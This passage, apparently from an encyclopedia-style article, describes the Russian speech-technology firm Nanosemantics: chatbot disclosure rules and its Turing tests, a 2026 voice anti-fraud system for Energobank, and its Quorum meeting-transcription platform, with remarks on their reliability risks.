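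Another question for regulators is whether a chatbot must reveal that it is a program, a duty the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Nanosemantics has regularly run Russian-language Turing tests, contests in which judges chat with a hidden partner and guess whether it is a person. A program's score is the share of judges it convinces that it is human. The judges have agreed to take part and know they may be talking to software, but a customer who phones a company may not know this.

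### Products in 2026

Nanosemantics was still selling speech technology in 2026. In June, CNews' *«Наносемантика» внедрила речевые технологии в антифрод-систему АКБ «Энергобанк»* (2026) announced that the company had built its speech recogniser and synthesiser into the anti-fraud system of Energobank, a regional bank in Tatarstan with 28 offices. When an anti-fraud system flags a payment, call-centre staff usually ask the customer whether it is genuine, and the new system automates part of that work. Most likely it asks the customer by phone, and the bank releases or blocks the payment according to the reply.

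The recogniser has to distinguish only a few kinds of answer, so it can be more reliable here than in open conversation. Mishearing a "yes" delays the customer, but mishearing a "no" may lead the bank to send money to a thief, so a safe design would ask again or bring in a person whenever the answer is uncertain. Correct recognition would still not show who was speaking, so a thief with the customer's phone could approve the payment unless the bank made another check. The announcement contains no figures for fraud prevented or errors made.

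The Quorum platform followed on 4 August. It transcribes meetings on a client's own network, writes the minutes and analyses the discussion. The company argued in CNews that employees often spend up to half as long on this paperwork as they did in the meeting, and that some decisions get lost in their notes. Quorum has a harder task than the Energobank system because several people may talk at once and use names or technical terms that are new to the recogniser. A mistake in the transcript can also carry over into the minutes, where a reader who missed the meeting is unlikely to notice it.
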